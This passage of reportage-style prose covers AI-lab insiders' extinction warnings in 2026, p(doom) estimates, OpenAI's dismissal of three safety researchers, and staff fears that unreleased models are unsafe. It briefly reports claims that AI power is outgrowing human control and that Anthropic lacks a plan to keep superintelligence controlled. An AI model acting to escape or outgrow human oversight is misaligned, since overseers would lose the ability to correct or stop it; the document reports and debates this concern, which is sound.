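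Jacob Coxon was less diplomatic when he resigned in September, after about three years in AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation post, he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He said AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that the post passed 150 million views.

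Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then backed him up, saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the risk over the next ten years above 10%. He also thought Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Hubinger's number shocked many people outside the companies, but it wasn't unusual. Hinton had estimated the risk at 10–20%, and Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". People inside the laboratories traded such figures so routinely that they called them "p(doom)". Axios suggested that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas everyone else hears it as they would an engineer's estimate that an aeroplane will crash. Fermi and Rabi had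 disagreed about a 10% chance in a similar way.

The researchers had therefore stopped avoiding the subject among themselves well before the public noticed. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In Montreal ten years earlier, the student had been worried while the professor was not. This pattern of greater concern among senior people may not hold elsewhere, since Anthropic attracts people who care about safety.

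Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning might complicate the offering, which would make marketing an unlikely motive. Coxon had also left the company two months before his shares would have vested, and told Axios he had nothing left to gain from raising its value.

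A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", while Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for colleagues.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

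The three gave different accounts of what the company had told them, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had given access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied sharing any. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

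OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and agreed with the recommendations the three had made. METR declined to comment.

Without more evidence from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee who opens an executive's email may deserve dismissal whatever her views on safety. But a company that wants to get rid of someone can easily find a breach of the rules. The reasons the three reported concerned contact with outsiders and access to email, and none of them reported that OpenAI had objected to a general warning about extinction.

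The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because it didn't say publicly which actions had broken the rules. Wang warned former colleagues that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next, without being told why".

The risk of speaking openly seems to have shifted, at least partly, from academic reputation to employment. A student who worries about extinction can now cite two of the founders of deep learning, and an employee can give a 10% chance of catastrophe when the chief executive has given a higher one. But an employee who tells outsiders what a particular system did, or criticises the company's precautions, may risk a salary and shares worth a lot of money. That kind of information is also more useful to the public than another estimate of the odds.

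Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful systems they had built. Her sources also said that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast. Over a thousand people had signed a general request in July, but for doubts about specific models Mills had to rely on more than two dozen sources described as familiar with the internal debates, which usually means that they don't want to be named. Nobody outside the companies could examine the unreleased models, so readers couldn't check whether the fears were justified.
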